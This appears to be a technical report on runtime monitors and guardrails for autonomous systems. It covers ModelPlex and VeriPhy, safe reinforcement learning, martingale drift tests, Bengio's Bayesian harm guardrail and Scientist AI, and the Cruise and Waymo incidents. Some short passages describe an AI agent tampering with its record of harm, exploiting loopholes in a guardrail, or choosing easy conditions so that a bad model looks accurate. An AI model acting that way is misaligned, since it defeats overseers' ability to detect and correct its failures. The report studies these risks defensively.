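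The controller monitors for a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system were small, with between 78 and 163 arithmetic and logical operations, and KeYmaera X derived each in under 24 seconds. Prediction monitors, which the strongest guarantee depends on, were much less developed and had the least evidence that they would work for vehicles. Mitsch and Platzer derived one only for the water tank, and had to carry out 31 of the 135 proof steps by hand.

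### When the real brakes are weaker than the model's

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and, in its model, full braking gives 6 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and braking actually gives only 4. While the car approaches the wall at a steady speed, every reading fits the model and every monitor passes. At 36.4 metres from the wall, the switch transfers control to the backup, which brakes as hard as it can. A tenth of a second later, the speed should be 19.4 metres per second, but the sensors show 19.6. The model monitor fails on this reading, the first that could have revealed the error.

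By the time the alarm comes, the crash is unavoidable. Stopping from 20 metres per second at the true braking rate takes 50 metres, and the car had only 36.4 when it began to brake. At the alarm, the car needs another 48.0 metres and has 34.4. The alarm would switch control to the backup, but the backup is already in control and braking as hard as it can. The car hits the wall at 10.4 metres per second, or about 38 km/h.

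In its case for early detection, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) claims only that a violation would be recoverable "in the model" if the fallback stepped in when the violation began. In the model, this car stops within 33.3 metres, but the real car could not have stopped in time even if the alarm had come a tenth of a second sooner.

ModelPlex takes its fail-safe action from the controller in the verified model, so the backup depends on the same assumption about braking as the main controller's limits and the timing of the switch. If the value for b is too high, the limits are too loose, the switch comes too late and the backup is too weak. Normal driving doesn't reveal this common-cause failure. Cruising and gentle braking look the same whether the brakes can deliver 4 or 6, so the first test of the assumption is an emergency. Auto GCAS has a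 similar weakness. An F-16 that could no longer pull 5 g would start its recovery too late, even with an accurate terrain map.

The most direct remedy is to use conservative numbers. Setting b to 4 raises the switching distance from 36.4 to 53.5 metres, so the car must keep another 17 metres away at this speed, even on a dry road. Allowing for ice, with b at 1, would raise the distance to 208 metres. The proof does not have to change, because it can leave b as a symbol and so cover every positive value. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes its name from proofs of this sort.

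The proof about the backup itself has to allow for weak brakes. Leaving b at 6 and letting the prediction monitor tolerate an error of 2 metres per second squared is not enough. This moves the switch by only about 0.7 metres, because the monitor predicts one period ahead and then checks the result against an invariant still based on strong brakes.

Another remedy is to test the assumption while there is still room to stop. If the car brakes fully for a tenth of a second at 60 metres, the readings show 19.6 metres per second instead of 19.4, and the car still has 58 metres in which to make a stop that takes 48. The test has to use hard braking, because brakes that can deliver only 4 metres per second squared will still meet a request for 2. It also has to last long enough for the result to stand out from sensor error. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.15 metres per second, the difference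 between two readings can be wrong by 0.3. A gap of 0.2 could then be sensor error, so the test has to last two periods, until the gap is 0.4. If errors are random and have no firm limit, a statistical test is needed. Even a clear pass applies only to the stretch of road where the car made the test.

A backup with weaker assumptions, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, helps only if it does not depend on the assumption that has failed. Steering into an empty lane could save a car with worn brake pads, but it would be little use on ice because it requires grip between the tyres and the road. For each backup, a designer therefore needs a list of the assumptions it depends on and some evidence that they would still hold during the failures that trigger it.

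### VeriPhy: from the proof to machine code

A monitor derived this way is a formula about real numbers, but a computer uses numbers of limited precision and runs code produced by a compiler. A rounding error or a compiler bug could mean that the proof doesn't hold for the code that runs. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) connects the model to the machine code with a chain of proofs.

VeriPhy generates a program that wraps an untrusted controller, as in Simplex. The controller monitor determines when the program substitutes the fallback. After sending each command to the motors, the program reads the sensors and checks whether the physical surroundings have behaved as modelled.

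The program represents each quantity by a pair of 32-bit integers, with the true value somewhere between them. When two intervals overlap, the program may be unable to tell which quantity is larger. It then records "unknown" and treats it as a failure. Bohrer and colleagues proved that any check that passes with intervals would also pass with exact numbers. They wrote the program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct.

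The remaining trusted base includes the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a hand-written parser, and the software that settled the arithmetic in the proofs. KeYmaera X needs less trust than it did in ModelPlex, because a second prover's verified checker confirms its work. The untrusted controller must also not be able to write to the program's memory. The proof allows the program to stop with an out-of-memory error, so it does not guarantee that the safeguard will keep running.

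The proof also assumes that the sensor and motor drivers work correctly. Bohrer and colleagues experimented with a small commercial robot whose laser distance sensor could be off by 3 centimetres and detected obstacles about 94% of the time. The guarantee applies only when the readings are sound, so it does not cover a missed obstacle, however carefully the compiler has been checked.

The robot's top speed was 25 centimetres per second, and each control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds. The model assumed that the robot could stop instantly, so to keep moving it needed at least as much room as it could cover in the longest cycle at top speed, which is 25 × 0.22 = 5.5 centimetres. The real robot took about 2.5 centimetres to stop, so the team built that margin into the sensed distance. This is an example of the first remedy, in which a conservative adjustment makes a false model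 usable.

The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove at 10 to 25 centimetres per second. One controller behaved correctly, while a faulty one accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it, and followed the obstacle when it moved away. Bohrer and colleagues report no excessive false alarms. These results are encouraging for the software, but a slow robot with strong brakes is an easy test of the physics.

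VeriPhy's protection is much weaker against a broken physical model than against a bad command. If the physical check fails, its program leaves the control loop and returns control to ordinary code, which may attempt an unverified recovery. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback's safety "cannot be guaranteed" when the physical assumptions fail. Their simulations included large disturbances and an obstacle that moved maliciously. They report in the paper's text that the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but they mention a collision caused by the environment in the caption to the plot of those runs.

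A follow-up, *A Formal Safety Net* (2019), applied the same tools to robots that accelerate and steer between waypoints in two dimensions. It added a proof of liveness, meaning that the robot can reach its destination as well as avoid harm.

### What a learning agent should do outside its model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. This reduces the need for a correct model, but some of the errors may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses ModelPlex to restrict the trials. At each step, its algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, applies the model monitor to what has just happened. If the check passes, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits. If the check fails, the agent may take any action.

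They proved that if the environment follows the model, the agent stays safe during and after training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. They argue for lifting the restrictions when the model is wrong, because the list of permitted actions is then no longer justified and may even exclude the best option. For example, the car with weak brakes is only permitted to brake, even though swerving might be its only chance of missing the wall.

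But a model that is wrong in one respect may still be right in others. A car with weak brakes should still brake rather than accelerate towards a wall, since braking cuts the impact speed from 19.6 to 10.4 metres per second. The agent is also poorly prepared for its new freedom if it has always trained within the model, because it has no experience of the actions that the model ruled out. A narrower rule could keep the best-supported restrictions and drop those that depend on the failed assumption, but the monitor would have to identify which assumption had failed. ModelPlex detects that something is wrong, but diagnosis requires other methods.

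Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated cruise control that followed another car. In the first experiment, the model was accurate. After 100,000 training steps, they tried the learned behaviour from 12,848 starting positions. The agent crashed from 10,492 of them (82%) without the monitors and from none with them.

The safe agent drove poorly, however. It lost the car ahead from 12,375 positions and followed steadily from only 473, or about 4%. The unrestricted agent followed steadily from even fewer, 72. Fulton and Platzer write that the safe agent also fell behind less often than the unrestricted one, but in their table it fell behind more than five times as often. The proof guaranteed only that the agent would not crash, and the experimental results support that guarantee.

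Next they made the model inaccurate by moving the cars two units closer together with a 5% probability, so the safety theorem no longer applied. The monitors were still useful. The monitored agent crashed from 3 to 7 starting positions, depending on how long it had trained, while the unrestricted agent crashed from more than 10,500.

They also tried a version that earned a reward for returning to situations the model could explain. This reduced crashes from 41 to 34 with a 50% chance of disturbance, and from 18 to 16 with a 25% chance. Differences this small could be due to chance. The disturbance also favoured this approach, because each jump was over at once and the cars then moved as modelled again. A car with weak brakes would depart from its model every time it braked hard, so it would have no accurate model to return to.

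In that case the model has to change. Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that learning safely within one accurate model is not enough for systems in complex surroundings, and introduces model updates that preserve verification. For the car, such an update might replace 6 with 4 in the braking rule, and would have to happen before the car came within 50 metres of the wall.

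### Neural controllers and full driving software

The controller monitor checks only commands, so it works the same way whether they come from a table, as in Fulton and Platzer's experiments, or from a neural network with billions of parameters. Researchers have also tried to prove neural controllers safe before deployment. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this in the logic behind ModelPlex, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. If engineers proved that every output of a network obeyed the rule, the vehicle would no longer need a controller monitor. It would still need a model monitor, because a proof about the network doesn't ensure that the vehicle will move as the model predicts, for example on a wet road. Engineers would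 also have to check the proof again whenever the network changed, so they would lose the advantage Simplex has for a system that is still learning.

Developers sometimes train a second network as a certificate of safety, which plays roughly the same role as the invariant in a handwritten proof. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) is about verifying such certificates at run time.

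*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a Simplex arrangement for vehicles and machines that use foundation models (large networks trained for general purposes). It describes the arrangement as separating a controller's capability from its authority. The plan has the same gap as the braking example if the simple controller also depends on the assumption that has just failed.

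Applications to real driving software are at an earlier stage. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) reports that researchers had previously tried ModelPlex on autonomous vehicles only in simple simulators. Ishii applied the idea by hand to one component of Autoware, an open-source driving system also used on real roads. The component turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands about every 0.03 seconds. Its exact control law was too complicated to verify, so Ishii adapted the waypoint model from *A Formal Safety Net*, which allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits, and proved safety and liveness for the adapted model.

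Ishii then checked whether Autoware's behaviour stayed within those limits on simulated drives through the Shinjuku district of Tokyo. The car reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. The controller used conventional methods, not a neural network. The proof takes the planned path as given, so it offers no protection if the car fails to see a pedestrian. Ishii ran the checks on recordings after each drive, so a failed check could not have triggered a backup.

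## Deciding when a probabilistic model of the world has failed

The monitors derived from proofs raise an alarm when a reading falls outside what the model allows, but a probabilistic model rules out almost nothing. If it predicts a fault on 1% of a driverless car's trips, a fault on the first trip is unlikely but possible, and so is another on the second. Ten in a row would discredit the model, although no single trip refuted it. A monitor for such a model therefore has to accumulate evidence and needs a rule for when it has enough to raise an alarm.

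### Betting against the model

The mathematician Jean Ville supplied such a rule in 1939, in the form of a gambling game. Treat the model's probabilities as betting odds. A gambler who thinks the odds are wrong starts with one dollar and stakes all of it on every trip, divided according to a rival set of probabilities. If the model gave probability p to what happened and the rival gave it q, the gambler's money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio q/p. After t trips the gambler has

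M = (q₁/p₁) × (q₂/p₂) × … × (qₜ/pₜ)

Statisticians call this running product a test martingale. Suppose the rival belief is that 5% of trips have a fault, rather than the model's 1%. A fault then multiplies the money by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a trip without one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the model is true, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain, and a large gain is evidence against the model.

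Ville's inequality limits how often this evidence misleads. If the model is true, then for any α between 0 and 1

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. If a gambler started with one dollar, planned to stop on reaching 1/α dollars, and had a probability above α of getting there, they would finish with more than one dollar on average.

Because the inequality covers all checks together, the monitor can check M after every trip for years and the total chance of a false alarm stays below α. Ordinary significance tests don't limit this total when they are repeated. A monitor that ran a test with a 0.1% error rate on each new batch of trips would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 batches.

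*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a converse that Ville also proved. Whenever a model gives an event a probability below ε, there is a betting strategy that turns one dollar into more than 1/ε dollars if the event happens. A designer can therefore turn any pattern improbable enough to count as falsification into a bet, provided they think of it beforehand. Designers of such monitors keep using this construction for the reason stated in the title of *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020).

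### How many faults it takes

If the true fault rate is 5%, the logarithm of M grows on average by

0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041

per trip. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. With α = 0.001, the alarm sounds when M reaches 1,000, which is 6.9 nats. That takes about 167 trips, and some eight of them have faults. (The true average is a little higher, because evidence arrives in jumps and overshoots the threshold.)

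| Limit on false alarms (α) | M needed for an alarm | Approximate trips | Approximate faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 73 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 112 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 167 | 8 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 335 | 17 |

Going from the third row to the fourth makes false alarms a thousand times rarer and only doubles the delay. This is a better trade-off than Auto GCAS's time margin provides, but some delay always remains. A fleet of cars that pools its data may complete 167 trips in minutes, but about eight faults will still occur during those trips. To limit the effect of the delay, the car could respond in stages, slowing down when M reaches 20, after about four faults, and no longer taking passengers when M reaches 1,000.

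Smaller errors take far longer to find. If the true rate is 2% and the test bets on 2%, the alarm takes about 1,765 trips and 35 faults. If the test bets on 5% instead, M tends to shrink and the alarm may never come, because M tends to grow only when the true rate exceeds about 2.5%. Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection, which depends on the bet. The usual remedy is to split the money between bets. Putting half on 5% and half on 2% allows the test to detect either rate, and adds only about 17 trips to the delay when the true rate is 5%.

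The alarm is slower if the model was right for a long time before it failed. During 1,000 trips at the predicted fault rate of 1%, the gambler who bets on 5% loses nearly everything. If the rate then jumps to 5%, M first has to recover, so the alarm takes about 766 trips and 38 faults. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, avoids this delay by adding up the evidence from every possible starting point, including the moment of the change. With a threshold of 20,000, it would need roughly 240 trips at most, however long the model had been right. However, it replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a limit on their frequency, here an average of at least 20,000 trips before one occurs.

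Designers who know how long the monitor will run can also lower the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that 1/α can be needlessly strict and derives a lower value for a period fixed in advance. The monitor can stop early, but if it runs past that period, it may lose its protection against false alarms.

### Testing whether the data have changed

So far, both the model and its rival have assigned a probability to every possible outcome. Many deployed systems have no such model. A conformal test martingale needs only a record of earlier cases and tests whether new cases still look like them. More precisely, it tests whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

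The monitor gives each case a strangeness score, such as the size of the AI system's prediction error. For each new case, it records the proportion p of earlier cases that are at least as strange, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor can bet that p will be small, for example by multiplying its money by 1.5 − p. A case stranger than 98% of the others multiplies the money by 1.48, and an unremarkable one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Ville's inequality applies as before.

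Exchangeability is often too strict a condition for a safety monitor, because an ordinary conformal test raises an alarm whether a change in the data makes predictions better or worse. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predictions may get better if a hospital's patients become somewhat younger, but they may become dangerous if the patients become much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe strikes children.

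WATCH runs two tests. One checks only the inputs, such as patients' ages, for a shift. When it detects one, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. The main test checks whether the predictions hold up after this correction. An alarm from the main test alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, as with the new microbe. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the correction to work.

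In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues fed a neural network 3,000 cases from a survey of American medical spending and introduced a harmless shift after the 500th. The ordinary test raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not, and the network's predicted ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. When photographs were artificially brightened, WATCH raised no alarm at mild levels but did at the most severe level.

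They also measured how long WATCH took to raise an alarm after a harmful change, compared with an earlier method that tracks how often the true value falls outside the stated ranges. Both methods had a 1% limit on false alarms.

| Data | WATCH, average cases before alarm | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 |

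WATCH was about as fast as ordinary conformal tests, so its advantage over them is that it raises fewer needless alarms. Its lead over the earlier method was smaller when both could restart after a change. Prinster and colleagues describe their version as significantly faster in that setting too, but on the bicycle data the two were about equally fast, at 156 and 154 cases.

A delay of 116 cases could mean 116 patients. The main test also needs each outcome before it can score the prediction, and that may take days. No single case can multiply the money by more than 1.5, so reaching the threshold of 100 takes at least twelve cases, even in a total breakdown. These delays are reasonable for deciding when to retrain a network, but far too slow for taking over from a controller in the middle of a manoeuvre.

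Early versions of the WATCH paper left a condition out of the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the paper. The condition is that a new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. The experiments satisfy it, but an AI agent that reacts to the most recent event probably would not, and Prinster and colleagues leave agents to future work.

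### What these tests miss

Rare catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose the model puts the chance of a fatal crash at one in a million trips, but the true chance is one in 10,000. A crash multiplies M by 100, so at α = 0.001 the alarm normally sounds only after a second crash, at about 19,000 trips. The monitor would therefore detect this hundredfold error only after the kind of accidents it is meant to prevent. Designers can watch for more common warning signs, such as near misses, but then they need a separate argument that near misses and crashes rise together.

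A record without failures provides little assurance, for the reason Bloomfield and Rushby give about airliners. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles without an intervention would show that the failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles, but ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without an intervention.

Tests also cannot detect errors that depend on conditions nobody records. Suppose a model predicts faults on 1% of trips, whatever the weather, but faults actually happen only on ice, on 5% of icy trips. If one trip in five is icy, the overall rate is still 1%. If the log also omits the weather and icy trips occur at random, no test of the fault record can detect that the model understates the danger on ice by a factor of five.

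Finally, the system under test influences its own data. An agent that chooses its routes may keep to easy roads and so, even without intending to, make a poor model of difficult roads look accurate. People also adapt to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. An agent may also interfere with the record of harm, which is a problem for any method that learns from that record.

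### Blocking an action when a plausible theory predicts harm

A test martingale evaluates a model's predictions after the event. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of evidence before each action. Their system keeps many theories of the world and weighs them by how well they have predicted the data so far. They compare it to a committee of equally credible members, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the correct member is outvoted, but the highest estimate of harm from any member can never be below the correct member's.

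Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the system updates to a posterior probability using the data and Bayes' rule. The system then ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest. It counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction k of the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail, a form of gate, blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under any plausible theory.

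Bengio and colleagues proved that if k is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ highest P(harm) under any plausible theory

The proof uses the argument behind Ville's inequality. When the data come from the true theory, one divided by its posterior probability does not rise on average, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. The true theory therefore almost certainly stays among the plausible ones. Unlike a simpler bound in the same paper, this bound does not require the observations to be independent samples from a fixed source, which an acting agent's observations seldom are.

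The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that the system can calculate the posteriors exactly. Both assumptions are hard to meet. A complete theory of a city street would be enormous, and the open problems that Bengio and colleagues name include how to calculate the posteriors, how to search at run time for the most cautious plausible theory, and how to keep the agent from finding loopholes in a neural network that estimates the posteriors.

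Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, which gives 1,024 possible theories. Any reward above a certain level blew up the machine, so an agent that pursued higher rewards also risked an explosion. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and setting.

The guardrail seldom intervened when k was close to 1, and explosions were common. As k approached 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. A 99% guarantee would need a k below 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001, which is well within the range where the agent can do almost nothing. At large values of k, the guardrail overestimated harm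 in most cases but usually underestimated it for the actions that mattered most, those with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, and these errors were not visible in its overall accuracy.

Like model error, risk compounds over repeated actions. If each pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require limiting the risk to about 0.04% per pull.

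The bound offers some protection against tampering. While the system's record of harm is accurate, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm predict the same data, so the data cannot favour either one. Both remain plausible if k is small enough, and if the correct theory classes tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If that attempt succeeds, the data will favour the wrong theory, and the guardrail may not be able to block later attempts.

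### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without having goals. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' AI. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* names Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, as a possible partner.

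*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. It proposes training a network to approximate the posterior probability of any statement in ordinary language. The training data separate established facts from claims that somebody made, and training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail compares the estimated odds of harm with and without the release. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The network estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

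This rule uses one blended probability, whereas the 2024 guardrail used the most pessimistic plausible theory. If one of ten equally credible theories predicts certain harm and the others predict none, the blended estimate is 10% and the pessimistic one is 100%. The newer rule will block less, which makes it more practical, but the argument that made the earlier bound hold no longer applies.

The 2026 paper's main theorem instead bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous network. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained ones with similar accuracy, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Nobody can calculate either number directly. To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues consider a harm that requires 10,000 separate misjudgements, each with a 1% chance, and get 10 to the power −20,000. Unlike the theorem,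 this figure assumes, as they acknowledge, that the misjudgements are independent. A single blind spot, such as one about slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 misjudgements, so the figure gives little idea of the real risk.

The theorem also leaves open whether the posterior is right about the world. Bengio and colleagues guarantee safety only relative to the posterior, and exclude honest mistakes caused by missing data or too little computing power. They also note that many answers, each acceptable alone, could add up to an unacceptable risk, and that an agent needs a safe default action if the guardrail rejects its proposed one. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. A Scientist AI guardrail would therefore still need a monitor and a backup.

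### When every model has been refuted

Bayes' rule only compares the theories it is given, and their posterior probabilities always add up to 1, so the posterior does not show when all of them are wrong. Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain that, with independent samples, the posterior then settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth.

Suppose the list contains only two theories, that 1% of trips have faults and that 2% do, but the true rate is 5%. After 424 trips, the posterior odds typically favour the 2% theory by about 40,000 to 1, so Bayes' rule assigns it nearly all the probability. By then, a test martingale that bets on 5% has typically also reached 1,000 against the 2% theory, which is enough to reject it, and it reached 1,000 against the 1% theory much earlier.

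The two methods therefore work best together. The guardrail can use the posterior to judge actions while a separate test runs against every theory. The system rejects the whole list once the martingale against every theory is at least 1/α. A longer list needs no stricter threshold, because a false alarm requires rejecting the true theory along with the rest, and the chance of that is still at most α. The same rule suits world models that give a set of probabilities instead of a single one, like those Dalrymple and colleagues propose for pedestrians.

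After such an alarm, neither the estimates of harm nor any proof that relied on the list of theories can be trusted. The verifier's approval should lapse, and control should pass to a backup that relies on none of the refuted theories, not even the least bad one. The slot-machine game could end when the guardrail had rejected every arm, but a moving car still has to be controlled.

Engineers can then add new theories, but the data that suggested a theory cannot also independently test it. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that Ville's inequality does not justify changing the later experiment or the test martingale along the way. The simplest course is to start a new test at M = 1 on fresh data and keep the system under tighter limits until it has built up a record.

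## Driverless cars and the choice of a safe state

When a monitor in a driverless car raises an alarm, the backup nearly always responds by stopping the car. Two incidents in San Francisco showed that this response can cause harm. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. During a power cut in December 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, waited at dark traffic signals and added to the congestion.

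### Where a car may drive and how it stops

A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to drive. A draft of the United Nations rules adopted in 2026 required makers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

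These conditions are assumptions of the car's world model, so a runtime monitor has to check them. The car can easily confirm that it is in the permitted area and on a permitted type of road by comparing its position with a map. Weather is harder to check, because the car has to judge from its cameras and lidars (laser sensors) how well those same sensors can see. The monitor must also act before the car leaves the domain. Otherwise, the car might have to look for a parking place in fog that is already too thick to drive in.

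The car should then reach a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering body SAE International. SAE defines it as a condition to which a user or the system may bring the car to reduce the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors*, 2019).

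"Reduce" is a weaker requirement than "minimal" suggests. According to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the British standards body defined the term in January 2020 as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised, but by June it required only a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk. Stanford CIS (2022) points out that the term could also mean either the condition a car can attain with its existing driving software or the condition people would expect of a car in that situation. If the software cannot find the hard shoulder, the best it can do may be to stop in a motorway lane, which J3016's definition allows.

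Cruise ranked its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained. With a moderate fault, the car could still pull over to a safe place at the roadside. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system slowed it gradually while steering it away from places such as intersections. If it lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its lane. A stop at the roadside is usually safer than one in traffic, but it depends on more of the equipment that may have failed, because the car has to perceive its surroundings, read its map and plan a path to get there. An international standard on these manoeuvres, ISO (2024), also distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder, but does not cover how a car detects that it needs to stop.

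### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) released an investigation of the collision that included a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise had hired. At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

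| Time (seconds) | What happened | What the Cruise car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The pedestrian and the Nissan were on a collision course | Predicted both paths, but did not consider that the two might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | Predicted that neither would enter the car's path |
| −0.78 | She landed in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Tracked her only intermittently |
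| −0.25 | The car was travelling at 19.1 mph | Detected "occupied space" ahead and began to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, then ran over her | Recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped with her underneath | Rejected the spot as a stopping place |
| 1.83 | The car moved off again | Began to pull over |
| 5.8 | One wheel's rotation no longer matched the others' | Detected a fault and began to stop |
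| 8.8 | The car stopped for good | |

The software was designed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a severe collision, and to pull over out of traffic after a less severe one. The choice depended partly on where the impact was. Just before this impact, the lidars detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software pulled the car over.

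The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The fallback used the same tracking data and map as the main system, so it acted on the same false information, much as the backup in the earlier braking example relied on the model's brakes. Cruise's designers had cautiously made the software treat any unidentified object as a person, but they were less cautious about where that person might be.

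The check that finally stopped the car compared the rotation of its wheels, which the trapped pedestrian was disturbing. It played no part in detecting people. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who combines the investigation's timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The wheel check is good evidence for monitors that use different sensors from the main system, although it did not react until four seconds after the car had moved off. A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

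Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that the car might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. But Exponent also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the car's impact would have been early enough to avoid hitting her, and the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point.

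Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. It had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so nobody could have intervened. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote help after any collision, and suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the hurry to clear the road.

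Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of the driving system. Cruise changed the collision-detection software and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it is one per 100 million. One collision is not enough to establish the rate, but it fits one per 10 million miles much better. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

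### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

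Waymo does not call these waits minimal risk conditions, and it had designed the cars to handle dark traffic signals. But a car waiting for an answer blocks the traffic behind it just as a broken-down car would.

Waymo's account includes no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a simple model with invented numbers shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area, each asks for confirmation once every 10 minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If all the cars were moving, they would make 80 requests a minute. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue grows until 400 cars are moving and 400 are waiting. In general, if each of N cars makes r requests per minute of driving and the staff can answer C per minute, the average wait once Nr exceeds C is about

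N/C − 1/r minutes

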